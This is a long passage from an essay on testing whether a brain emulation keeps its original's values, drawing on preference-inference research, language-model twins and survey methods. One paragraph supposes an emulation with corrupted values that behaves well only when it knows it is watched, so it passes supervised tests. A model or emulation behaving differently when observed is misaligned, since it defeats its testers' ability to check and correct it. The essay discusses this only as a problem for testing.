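A second objection is that small changes in the wording of a question, such as making it more polite, can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers can test many wordings and that framing also affects people's answers. Neither reply solves the problem when the twin is used as a baseline, because if it ranks family above honesty under one wording and below it under another, its builders need other evidence to decide which answer is the person's.

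Patients may also object to the source of a prediction, such as posts they wrote to amuse their friends. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the P4 altogether or exclude particular sources. Commentators on the proposal suggested letting people review the P4's predictions while they are still well and correct them in an advance directive. A person preparing for a brain scan could review a twin's predictions in the same way, and the corrections would be their own statements. As with a sideload, they should answer the questions themselves first.

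There is little evidence for the P4 itself. In 2024, Earp and colleagues cited the Dennett model and a model fine-tuned on academic writing by three of them, but acknowledged that both concerned writing and argument rather than treatment wishes. By April 2026 they had still not finished and tested a detailed prototype. They also cited the 85 percent figure for interview twins as if it were raw accuracy.

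Other researchers, including two of the P4's critics, tested a related predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. Earp and colleagues report that its accuracy reached 70.6 percent, which its developers described as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. But the predictor learned from survey data, so the result doesn't show what emails or messages would add. The comparison with the 68 percent for surrogates is also rough, because the two figures come from different people and different questions. The preferences were survey answers, so the test measured stated opinions about treatment rather than decisions with real consequences for the participants.

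Even a much better predictor might not score far above 70 percent, because patients change their minds. According to a systematic review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30 percent of patients change theirs unpredictably. Test-retest agreement is therefore the right benchmark here too, although the 30 percent figure doesn't directly limit accuracy, since someone may change one preference and keep the rest.

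The hardest problem is checking a prediction about someone who can no longer answer. Patients who never recover cannot confirm it, and those who do recover may have changed because of the illness, so their answers may differ from those they would have given before. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest two kinds of test. In one, healthy people say what they would want in hypothetical situations, and researchers compare their answers with predictions from relatives and from the P4. In the other, researchers record the preferences of people who are close to losing the ability to decide, then ask them again if they recover.

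The second kind of test could also help with emulation by showing how much a person's stated priorities usually shift after a severe illness. Testers could then check whether an emulation's priorities had shifted further. The comparison would be rough, because an illness can damage the brain and an emulation would face changes that no patient has faced. But it would give testers some evidence of how much change to expect after a life-changing event, which a twin trained only on old messages cannot provide.

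## What a record without experimental control cannot establish

A complete and accurate archive can still give a wrong picture of what someone values. Suppose a man's bank statements show that he gave £20 to a hospice every month for ten years. He may care about dying people, but he may also have given because his employer posted a list of donors, because he thought his mother's place there depended on it, or because cancelling the payment was too much trouble. In an experiment, a researcher could remove these other reasons one at a time and see which removal made him stop. Someone reading the statements can only infer which reasons were present, and all of them may have been present every month.

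### Options missing from the record

A choice is evidence of a value only in comparison with what the person turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot infers people's preferences by watching them but is wrong about the options they were choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stops her noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

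They use a common formula for people who usually, but not always, pick what they like best. If *r*(*c*) is how much someone likes option *c*, and *C* is their choice set, the probability that they choose *c* is

*P*(*c*) = exp(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*r*(*c*′))

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*, and a higher β means that the person picks their favourite more consistently. Suppose β is 1 and the coffee buyer likes fair-trade coffee more than ordinary coffee by 1. If the shop has both, she buys fair-trade with a probability of about 0.73. If the ordinary coffee has sold out and she needs coffee, the probability is 1, and it would be 1 even if she cared nothing about growers. Her receipt from that day is no evidence of her values, but it looks the same as the others.

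Freedman and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person chose a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred the person's preferences from a wrong list of possible routes. For all five kinds of error they tested, the median loss in the quality of the robot's later decisions was zero, because its conclusions usually changed too little to matter. In a few cases, however, the later decisions were very poor. The worst errors occurred when the list omitted some available routes and included an unavailable route that was better than all the available ones. Similarly, a daughter who moved her father into a care home would look callous to a reader who wrongly assumed that he could have had nursing at home.

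Sometimes nobody can find out what options a person had when they made a decision. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2026) addresses this problem for whole populations by finding every mix of preferences that fits the observed choices and the little that is known about the options. This gives a range of possibilities instead of a single estimate. Someone building a value baseline could similarly list the values that would explain an old decision under each plausible set of options.

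### Money and duty

Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* retells a story about an economist whose friend admires a sports car and says he would like one. The economist replies that he wouldn't, because otherwise he would have bought it. The friend meant that he would like one if he had the money. A bank statement likewise doesn't show what someone would have done with more money. Someone who gives nothing to charity during five years of debt may be more generous than a rich neighbour who gives £50 a month.

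A long record can partly correct for this because incomes and prices change. The economist Paul Samuelson imagined observing what one person buys under many budgets and using those purchases to narrow down what the person would buy under others. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reported that economists rarely had such data for a single person. Twenty years of bank statements come much closer to providing it. If a woman's giving rose sharply each time her income did, a lack of money was probably holding it back, although her values may also have changed over the same years.

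Duty is harder to separate from values than money is. A father who pays child support under a court order shows only that he obeys the court. But a woman who visits her mother every week because she believes daughters should do so is acting on a value, and a baseline should record her sense of obligation. Her phone's location history would look the same if she went to avoid her brothers' anger. To tell the two motives apart, someone would need to know what she did when her brothers could not have found out.

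### Mistaken beliefs

People choose according to what they think will happen, so the same values can lead to different choices. Manski shows this with the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Many proposers offer half the money, and experimenters have taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski calculated the best offer from £10 for two kinds of proposer with three different beliefs about how the other player would respond.

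| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if they want as much money as possible | Offer if they care equally about both players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for £5 | £2.50 | £5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for £10 | £5 | £6.67 |

Four of the six offer exactly half, including two who care only about their own money. A selfish proposer with the first belief expects an offer of £2.50 to succeed three times in four, so he expects to earn £5.63 from it on average, more than the £5 he would keep by offering half. With the second belief, he expects the same offer to succeed only one time in three and to earn him £2.50 on average, so he does better by offering half.

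Manski's remedy is to ask people how likely they think each outcome is. Personal records sometimes already include these estimates. The man who refused to lend his brother £500 might have texted a friend that he would never get the money back. If an emulation of him had lost the memory of his brother failing to repay an earlier loan, it might lend the money. A tester who knew only about the refusal could then wrongly conclude that the emulation was more generous than the man, when it was only missing a memory.

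### Situations that people choose or avoid

People also influence which decisions they face. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door and warned some households with a flyer that gave the exact time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25 percent. When it also had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30 percent, mainly because people made fewer gifts under $10. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that saying no to the fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.50 if the charity was in the same state and $1.40 if it was elsewhere.

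Some of the small gifts were therefore a way to avoid saying no. Suppose a man hides from three out of four collectors and gives $3 to the fourth. His records might show a gift every time someone asked him, because they omit the times he pretended to be out. A baseline built from those records would overstate his generosity, and an emulation that refused all four collectors might be closer to his real attitude than the baseline would suggest.

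But choosing a situation can also express a value, sometimes more clearly than anything the person does once they are in it. A woman who volunteers at a shelter every Friday has arranged to meet people who need her help. A man who turns down a promotion because it would mean firing his friends has avoided a conflict between loyalty and ambition and shown which matters more to him. Letters, calendars and location histories can show whether someone seeks out people to help, which the dictator game can't do because the experimenter chooses the situation.

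This evidence still needs interpreting, because people with opposite values may choose the same situation. When experiments let people choose whether to play cooperation games, generous people may join to cooperate and selfish people may join to exploit them. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023), in *Sorting of trustees*, give this as a reason such experiments have had mixed results. A man who joins a neighbourhood tool-sharing scheme might want to lend his drill or only to borrow other people's, and the scheme's loan records would help to show which.

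### When the same pressure is always present

Suppose that the utility a person gets from giving to charity, compared with not giving, is

*U* = *a* + *rV* − *c*

Here *a* is how much they care about the cause, *r* is how much they care about looking generous, and *c* is the cost. *V* is 1 if other people are watching and 0 if nobody is. Their probability of giving follows the logistic rule, which is the formula for the coffee buyer's choice with only two options and β set to 1:

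*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

Maya cares about the cause and not about her reputation, while Tom cares only about his reputation. Giving costs each of them 1.

| | *a* | *r* | Utility when watched | Chance of giving when watched | Utility when unwatched | Chance of giving when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Tom | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |

If their records contain only gifts made in front of other people, nobody could tell Maya from Tom, even with 10,000 occasions for each. More data would make the estimate of *a* + *r*, which is 2 for both, more precise, but would not show how much of it is *a*. Anonymous trials would soon help tell them apart. Guessing "Maya" if the person gave and "Tom" otherwise would be right 73 percent of the time after one trial. Applying the same rule to what the person did in most trials would be right about 93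 percent of the time after nine independent trials and about 97 percent after fifteen.

The same problem would arise if a copying error replaced Maya's values with Tom's in an emulation of her. The emulation would pass any test in which it knew people were watching, and its makers would presumably watch it closely at first. An anonymous test would detect the error only if the emulation believed nobody could see its choices, and convincing it of that might be difficult.

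The missing variation sometimes comes from a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition of a choice for reasons unrelated to the person choosing. If Tom's employer stopped publishing its list of donors because the person who kept it had retired, a fall in Tom's giving the next month would be good evidence that he had cared about the list. It would be weaker evidence if his first child had been born that month, because the birth could also explain the fall.

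A church that replaced its collection bags with open baskets because the bags had worn out would also provide a natural experiment. Soetevent (2005), in *Anonymity in giving in a natural context*, made this change deliberately in 30 Dutch Baptist churches. For 29 weeks, each collection used either a closed bag or an open basket, chosen at random. The baskets let people see what their neighbours gave and how much was already there. Baskets initially raised giving to causes outside the church by about 10 percent, but the effect faded. They had no effect on giving to the church's own causes.

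Although the baskets were assigned at random, it is still uncertain why people gave more when the baskets were open. They may have wanted to impress their neighbours, or they may have taken their neighbours' gifts as a sign that an unfamiliar charity was good. Opening the basket changed both what others could see and what the giver could learn. Soetevent also had only the total for each collection, so he could not tell who had responded. Churchgoers' own notes of what they gave could have shown this, which is a good reason to keep records of ordinary choices when conditions change.

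Computer scientists have studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function (a score for every action in every situation) from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing choices in two suitably different environments is typically enough to recover this function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the observer, like an experimenter, chooses the environments that reveal the most about the reward function.

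*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that observing a single agent in an environment that changes over time could also work, as long as the agent's reward function stays the same. A long archive of someone who has moved house, changed jobs and been both rich and poor resembles this case. However, such results assume the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, as we assumed that Maya and Tom both follow the logistic rule. People do not follow such a rule exactly.

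### What someone wants and how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person with two parts: a reward function, *R*, which contains what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation:

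*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, π, which is far more than any archive or laboratory could provide. Even then, every possible reward function fits the policy when combined with some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always follow π. A woman who gives to a food bank might want to feed people and be good at it. Or she might want nothing and act by rote, or want people to starve and be consistently bad at bringing it about.

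This applies to Maya too. An observer could explain her behaviour by supposing that giving has a utility of −1 for her and that she tends to pick the option she likes less. She would then still give with probability 0.73, watched or unwatched. The anonymous test distinguished her from Tom only because we assumed that both tend to choose what they prefer.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, does not necessarily rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, one absurd explanation needs little more than the policy and an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to a program, so "wants to help and is competent" and "wants to harm and always fails"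 are about equally simple.

They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is the weakest part of the argument, and they call it a conjecture. A realistic account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate everything a person does, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest description of many events. But the reversed explanation would be almost as short, and which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language.

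The result shows that we can't learn what someone wants from behaviour alone, but we may still be able to learn it by adding assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Few people would object to assuming that Maya is not trying to fail, and that assumption is enough to reject the reversed explanation.

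A man who never saves might value living for the present, or he might want security and be bad at planning. If an emulation of him began to save, its makers would have to decide whether its values had changed or its planning had improved. Economists have suggested ways to decide which choices best reflect a person's preferences. According to a summary on the economics blog Healthcare Economist (2008), these include giving more weight to choices people make after long experience and to active decisions, in which they can't just accept a default. By that standard, a pension contribution the man chose after years of managing his own money is better evidence of how much he values security than one his employer set for him.

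Observing someone in other conditions also helps, although it still requires assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want his money and expect, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and expect from his confidence that he will beat her. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would settle the question for most people, because they would assume that she acts on what she knows.

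If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could also read the steps that led to her decision. Engineers could inspect an emulation this way, but they would first need to know what its neural activity meant.

There may also be no definite preferences underneath a person's mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat people as if a rational agent with stable preferences were hidden inside them. If someone gives freely in company but keeps their money when alone, perhaps neither is their "real" preference. A baseline can still record both patterns, and testers can check that the emulation shows both, without deciding which is the person's true value.

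### The reasons people write down

A diary can supply much of what a list of actions lacks. On the night before she resigned, the coffee buyer might have written that her employer had offered her a rise to stay, that she thought it would take her six months to find another job, and that she would have stayed if he had stopped asking her to lie. This entry would record the option she turned down, the consequence she expected and the change that would have reversed her decision. The last is especially useful because it describes the comparison an experimenter would have made. It is still only a prediction about herself, but if the employer had later dropped the demand and asked her back, her answer would have tested it.

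An account she wrote ten years later would be less reliable. If the company had collapsed soon after she left, she might remember having seen it coming, and a sacrifice she made for honesty would look like a sensible escape. This tendency to overestimate what one knew beforehand is called hindsight bias. An entry she wrote and dated before she knew the outcome would avoid this bias, as long as she didn't edit it afterwards.

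An early date helps less against self-justification, because people may look for a respectable reason before they act. A man who wants a quieter life may write that a care home would be best for his mother, and sincerely believe it. His other choices can help check this. If he had turned down a better home because it was further from the golf course, his stated reason would look doubtful. Entries in which people admit to something unflattering, such as pretending to be ill to avoid a visit, are usually more believable than entries that make them look good, although some people confess in order to seem modest.

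People can also change their explanation of the same decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions affected how people judged their own values. They also cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants which choices were rational, then gave them an argument for one answer, and some changed their minds. An interviewer who asks "Was it because of the lying?" may therefore influence the answer by suggesting a reason.

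Before a scan, someone could pick out from their old diaries the decisions for which they gave up the most. They could then explain each decision again without rereading the entries, and compare the two versions. Finding the same reason in both would not prove it was the true one, since people can repeat a flattering story for decades. But if the coffee buyer wrote at the time that she resigned because she was bored, and now remembers resigning over a lie, the person checking her emulation should know about both explanations.

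## How records and laboratory tests could be joined in one baseline

Even with more diaries, we might never learn whether the coffee buyer resigned over a lie or out of boredom. A laboratory test could at least measure how much money she will give up to avoid deceiving someone, although researchers can't ask her to risk her job. Records and tests might therefore each provide some of the evidence the other lacks.

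Since about 1990, researchers who study how people choose cars have combined records of real purchases, which they call revealed preferences, with choices in controlled surveys, which they call stated preferences. Larger cars usually cost more, so sales records alone make it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of price. A survey can offer a large, cheap car that no dealer sells. Similarly, an anonymous test can offer Maya and Tom a choice missing from their records, which contain only gifts made in front of other people.

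Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, used simulated buyers with known preferences to test when merging stated and revealed preference data works. Merging helped when both sources were sound, but if either was biased, it was unlikely to help and sometimes made the estimate worse. This is a good reason to keep a person's records and test results separate until someone has checked each for bias.

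### A proposed procedure

The following procedure for making a value baseline is a proposal that nobody has carried out. Most of its steps adapt methods that researchers have used for other purposes.

1. The person dates and freezes the archive. They note when and why they made each part of it, and record the day they first thought of having a baseline. An independent keeper takes a copy and computes a hash of the files, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
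2. The keeper holds out about twenty recent decisions, along with every message or payment that would reveal what the person chose.
3. Researchers extract the other important decisions with their choice sets. The entry for the coffee buyer's resignation would include the rise she turned down and anything about her options that nobody can now establish.
4. An interviewer asks the person about their reasons, before they reread old entries or talk to a twin of themselves.
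5. The person takes laboratory tests designed to separate the explanations that the archive leaves open.
6. The person repeats the tests several times over the following months, which shows how inconsistent they ordinarily are.

The held-out decisions are for testing the baseline. They would not work as a test of the emulation, because it would remember them. Researchers would use everything else to predict what the person chose, and if they predicted poorly, they would learn that they had misunderstood the archive while the person could still correct them. The keeper has to remove these decisions early, because an interviewer who had read about them might steer the conversation towards them.

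Entries written at the time should usually count for more than the interview when the two disagree about what someone used to think. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite a study that asked people to recall their attitudes from more than ten years earlier. Those who now viewed homosexuality more favourably tended to report, wrongly, that they had done so then too.

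For the coffee buyer, the fifth step might be a paid task in which she earns £5 for giving a stranger accurate advice and £15 for misleading them. Researchers could vary the extra payment, how dull the task is, and whether anyone could find out what she did. If she turned down the extra £10 in private, neither boredom nor concern for her reputation would explain it. The money at stake would still be far less than a salary.

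Researchers would not have time to test everything, so they would have to choose what to test. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) considers a researcher who has possibly biased observational estimates of two quantities but can run an experiment on only one. The best choice depends on the possible bias and the random error. A woman's location history may show very precisely how often she goes to church but not why. A test that distinguished between her possible motives could be more useful than a test of a value for which her records are few but easy to interpret.

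### Measuring ordinary inconsistency

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages.

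How often a person departs from their usual answer differs from how often two of their answers to the same question disagree. Someone who gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, independently each time, will give matching answers on two occasions 68 percent of the time. If they give their usual answer 94 percent of the time, the two will match 89 percent of the time. An emulation that matched the person 68 percent of the time might therefore be faithful on the hardest cases and badly wrong on the easiest, so each kind of question needs its own benchmark.

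Keswani and colleagues also found that some people took fewer features into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. If someone's answers move steadily in one direction, the later ones probably describe their current priorities better, although the person may only have grown tired of the task. If the answers go back and forth, the average across sessions describes those priorities better than any single session does.

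A retest can also make people look too consistent, because they may remember what they said. In studies that Rettig and Struminskaya review, between 60 and 88 percent of people correctly repeated an earlier answer within the same survey, and in one study about 40 percent did so after two weeks. Memory does not explain all of these repeated answers, since people may still hold the same opinion or give the same answer by chance. Rettig and Struminskaya therefore compared people who said they remembered their answer with people who said they did not. In their study of a German panel, some people still remembered their answer after four months, but far fewer than in the single-survey studies. People were more likely to remember extreme answers.

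If people seem more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier answers, testers might reject a faithful emulation for being less consistent. At least one retest should therefore come four months or more after the first test. Researchers can also disguise the repeated questions. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and swapped which patient appeared on the left. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which followed people for up to ten sessions, did the same.

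### Combining two scores

Suppose researchers estimate how often the coffee buyer would tell the truth when it costs her something. Her laboratory tests give a score of 0.60, or 60 percent of comparable occasions, with a standard error of 0.15 (the typical size of the random error). Her records give 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. The usual way to combine such estimates is inverse-variance weighting, in which each score's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

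Laboratory weight = 1 / 0.15² ≈ 44.4

Record weight = 1 / 0.10² = 100

Combined score = (44.4 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.80) / (44.4 + 100) ≈ 0.74

This calculation treats the record as free of bias. But she may have kept the letters that show her as honest and thrown away the others. Suppose the record's bias could go in either direction, averages zero, and has a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of the bias adds to the variance of the random error, so the record's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, and its weight falls to 20:

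Combined score = (44.4 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.80) / (44.4 + 20) ≈ 0.66

*Introducing the b-value* (2026) treats combining unbiased and possibly biased estimates as a problem of sensitivity analysis, which here means checking how the conclusion depends on the uncertain size of the bias.

| Standard deviation of the record's bias | Share of the weight given to the record | Combined score | Standard error |
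|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 31% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 12% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 0% | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The last row is a special case of a result that *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Gerber, Green and Kaplan. Someone who knows nothing about the bias in a record learns nothing from it about the quantity they want to measure, however large the record is.

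All the rows assume that the two scores measure the same thing, that the laboratory score is unbiased, that the errors in the two scores are independent, and that the record's bias is zero on average. Wu and colleagues call the last assumption not credible for a researcher who has one experiment and many observational studies, because biases usually have no reason to cancel out. It is doubtful here too, since people hide lies more often than honest acts. If records like hers overstated honesty by 0.15 on average, researchers should first reduce her record score to 0.65, and the combined score would be about 0.62 instead of 0.66.

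But they would need to know that average. Wu and colleagues show that estimating it from the same studies does not work. The combined estimate is then identical to the experiment's, but its reported uncertainty is smaller, so the researcher becomes more confident without having learned anything. Wu and colleagues propose calibration studies, which apply the same observational method to cases where the true answer is already known.

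For a value baseline, researchers could recruit a hundred volunteers who agree to have their honesty tested at unannounced moments over a year, perhaps by being handed too much change. The researchers would then score the volunteers' archives for honesty and compare the scores with the volunteers' behavior. The average gap would estimate the average bias in the archives, and the spread of the gaps, after allowing for random error, would estimate the standard deviation of that bias. These estimates would help only if the coffee buyer's archive was biased in much the same way as the volunteers' archives.

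The two sources may not be independent, because a wish to look honest may affect both a letter and a laboratory choice. The two scores would then agree because both were wrong in the same direction. Helveston and colleagues found that the standard statistical test for whether two sources can be merged may miss this problem. In one of their simulations, which had only three sets of real options, the test rejected merging just 23 percent of the time even though the sources reflected different preferences. The coffee buyer's scores are too imprecise for a useful check of this kind. They would have to differ by about 0.35 to reach statistical significance, so the check would miss a real bias of 0.20 in the record about four times in five.

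The number of items in an archive is also a poor guide to how much weight to give it. Helveston and colleagues point out that a large sales record can contain little information if everyone chose from the same few options, while a small survey can contain a great deal because its designers deliberately varied the options. Fifty well-designed choices might reveal more about one trade-off than hundreds of thousands of emails and web pages.

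Testers should compare an emulation's laboratory score with her laboratory score of 0.60 rather than with the combined score, because the emulation would have no archive of its own at first. Any bias shared by the two laboratory scores would cancel out. The combined score is more useful for estimating how she would have acted outside the laboratory. The baseline should also keep her original archive and laboratory scores so that later researchers can combine them differently.

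### An emulation that remembers its answers

A good emulation of the coffee buyer would remember resigning. It could then say yes from memory when asked whether she would leave a job rather than lie to customers, even if it no longer cared about honesty. Its answers about old decisions would therefore reveal less about its values the better it did on the tests of personal memory that Linssen and Koene suggest.

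The laboratory tests have the same weakness. A person can wait four months before a retest, but no time passes for an emulation between the scan and the moment someone switches it on. If the person took her last test a week before the scan, the emulation's memory of it would be a week old, even if someone switched it on twenty years after the scan.

Testers therefore need decisions that the emulation can't remember making, but the original person never made those decisions either, so there is no answer to compare with the emulation's. One solution is to write many cases that involve the same trade-off with different details, such as 100 cases that each set honesty against loyalty to a friend. Testers would give 50 of them, chosen at random, to the person before the scan and keep the other 50 secret until they test the emulation. They would then compare how often the person and the emulation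 chose honesty.

This comparison is less precise than matching answers one by one. If both chose honesty about 70 percent of the time, differences of up to about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 200 cases each, the margin would fall to about 9 points. Both figures hold only if the answers are independent, and the 9-point margin would require 400 different cases for a single pair of values.

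Other new cases could make a remembered action conflict with the value behind it. The coffee buyer once left a company to avoid lying. Suppose the emulation works for a company that is misleading its customers, and staying is the only way to get the truth to them. An emulation that kept only the habit of resigning would leave, while one that cared about customers knowing the truth might stay, although a person could also think that staying made them part of the deception. Testers would need the original's reasons from the interview to know which answer to expect.

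New cases don't remove the problem entirely, because the emulation could reason that it used to be someone who gave up a salary for honesty, and answer as that person would. A sideload working from a list of core facts would do much the same. A choice that required a real sacrifice, made when the emulation believed nobody was watching, would be harder to fake. But people also use their past to decide how to act, and testers could not always distinguish this from faking.

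### Why a language-model twin is a poor judge

Where answers are missing, testers could put any new question to a twin after the scan and compare its response with the emulation's. But the twin also makes mistakes, and these may hide the emulation's mistakes.

Park and colleagues' best twins chose the same survey answer as the person 72.8 percent of the time. If an emulation matched such a twin on 70 percent of the same questions, it could match the person on anywhere from 42.8 to 97.2 percent of them.

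An example with 1,000 questions shows the lower bound on agreement between the person and the emulation. The person matches the twin on 728 questions and the emulation matches it on 700. These add up to 1,428, so both must match the twin, and therefore each other, on at least 428 questions. If the overlap is exactly 428, the person alone matches the twin on 300 questions and the emulation alone matches it on 272. The person and the emulation give different answers on all of these other 572 questions, so they agree on 42.8 percent of the total.

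For the upper bound, suppose the overlap is as large as possible, so the person matches the twin on all 700 questions where the emulation does. The person also matches the twin on another 28 where the emulation does not, so the person and the emulation must differ on those. On the remaining 272, neither matches the twin, but they could give the same answer as each other. They would then agree on 972 questions, or 97.2 percent.

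If *a* is the person's agreement with the twin and *b* is the emulation's, and they add up to at least 1, the emulation's agreement with the person must lie between

*a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|

An emulation could match the twin as often as the person did, 72.8 percent of the time, and still agree with the person on as few as 45.6 percent of questions. A more accurate twin would raise that minimum. If the person and the emulation each matched the twin 95 percent of the time, they would agree with each other on at least 90 percent of questions.

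Knowing which questions the twin got wrong would also narrow the range, but testers can know this only for questions the person answered. For those questions, they could compare the emulation with the person's answers directly. They would need the twin for new questions, where they can't check whether it is wrong.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that, in research on groups, shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average answer and the overall spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. Comparing some twins with real people can correct an average error but can't supply information about individuals that the twins' answers lack. A twin that was right about most people could therefore still be wrong about the person who was scanned. Testers could reasonably use a twin to suggest new cases or find answers worth a closer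 look, but they shouldn't pass or fail an emulation based on the twin's answers.

### Matching a range of possible responses

Comparing how often a person and an emulation choose honesty, rather than matching each answer, is close to a criterion that Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes for AI models of particular people. Brunet argues that nobody should expect such a model to do exactly what the original does six months later, because the two will have had different experiences. Even the original would have acted differently if other things had happened. Over long periods, the model should instead match the person's "climate", which Brunet defines as

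*P*(response | history, context)

This is the probability of each response, given what has happened to the person and the situation they are in. Brunet compares it to weather forecasting, where nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but the season's usual rainfall is well known. The best possible copy would have the "same climate, different weather", meaning that its probabilities would match the person's but its response on a given occasion could differ.

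The probabilities have to depend on the situation. One woman might lie to her boss but never to her sister, and another might do the reverse. If each lied in 10 percent of her conversations overall, a test that ignored whom they were talking to would find no difference between them.

Brunet would estimate these probabilities using repeated tests in comparable contexts, matched situations for the person and the copy, and unfamiliar situations where habits help less. Testers would also need to know how much the person's own responses vary over the same length of time. This would take a lot of data from one person. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that an emulation chooses honesty over loyalty 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the original, testers would need about 80 independent answers from each. Schwartz's ten values form 45 pairs, so testing each pair separately in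 only one kind of situation would take about 3,600 answers from the person, or 60 hours at a minute each.

Some decisions can't be repeated. A man decides only once whether to leave his dying wife, and his choice does not show how likely he was to choose otherwise. Brunet acknowledges that nobody can observe every way a person's life might have gone, so any estimate of the climate depends partly on a model, and researchers should state its assumptions. For an emulation, the most important gap is in the history, because no record can show how the original would have responded after losing a biological body.

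The emulation's own probabilities might be much easier to measure. If its makers could save its state, they could ask it the same question a thousand times, restoring it each time so that it never remembered being asked before. Even then, all the answers would come from a single moment, while a person's answers also vary with sleep, mood and recent events. Questioning a mind this way would raise moral objections, and Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about the moral status of an emulation.

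Brunet's criterion is fairer than expecting identical behaviour, but it makes a single bad act hard to interpret. If an emulation betrayed a friend, its makers could say that the original might have done the same one time in fifty. The act would count strongly against the emulation only if other evidence showed that the original would almost never have done it.

### Consent, deletion and editing

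Much of the most useful evidence in an archive concerns other people. Messages about whether to lend a brother £500 may also describe his debts, his drinking or his marriage, and he never agreed to let researchers read them. The person being scanned can consent to the use of their own words but can't consent for their brother.

In Koo and colleagues' study, each participant's own browser read the exported chat log, and no data left the browser until the participant had reviewed a preview and agreed. The software replaced names with labels such as "conversation partner" before a language model processed the text. The researchers ran the model on computers they controlled, then deleted the messages and kept only the numerical ratings.

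Deleting the messages protects correspondents, but it would seriously damage a baseline. Nobody could later check whether a low rating came from a joke, or find out what options the person had when making a decision. As a compromise, researchers could extract the decisions, ask the correspondents involved about those passages, and leave the rest of the archive sealed with the keeper. Replacing names may not be enough to protect correspondents, because a sister will still recognise a family quarrel.

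Brunet's plan for experiments on personality models would require the modelled person's informed consent to how researchers use the material and for how long. It would also give the person a right to withdraw and require that the interviews eventually be destroyed. Brunet also wants researchers to consider the effect on close friends and relatives who act as judges, because they must doubt whether a loved one is still the same. The right to withdraw is harder to apply to a baseline, because the original can no longer exercise it after a destructive scan, and an emulation that inherited the right could delete the evidence that it had changed. The person should therefore decide before the scan who may destroy the archive and when.

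People may also delete material before the archive is frozen, for good or bad reasons. Suppose a man received 40 requests for money over ten years and agreed to 15. If he deletes ten of his refusals, he will appear to have agreed to 15 of 30, which raises his apparent rate from 37.5 to 50 percent even though no document is false. The keeper's hash would not reveal these earlier deletions, but bank statements and other people's copies might reveal some of them. If he wants to remove something private, or a correspondent asks him to, he could leave a note with its date and general subject so that researchers know something is missing.

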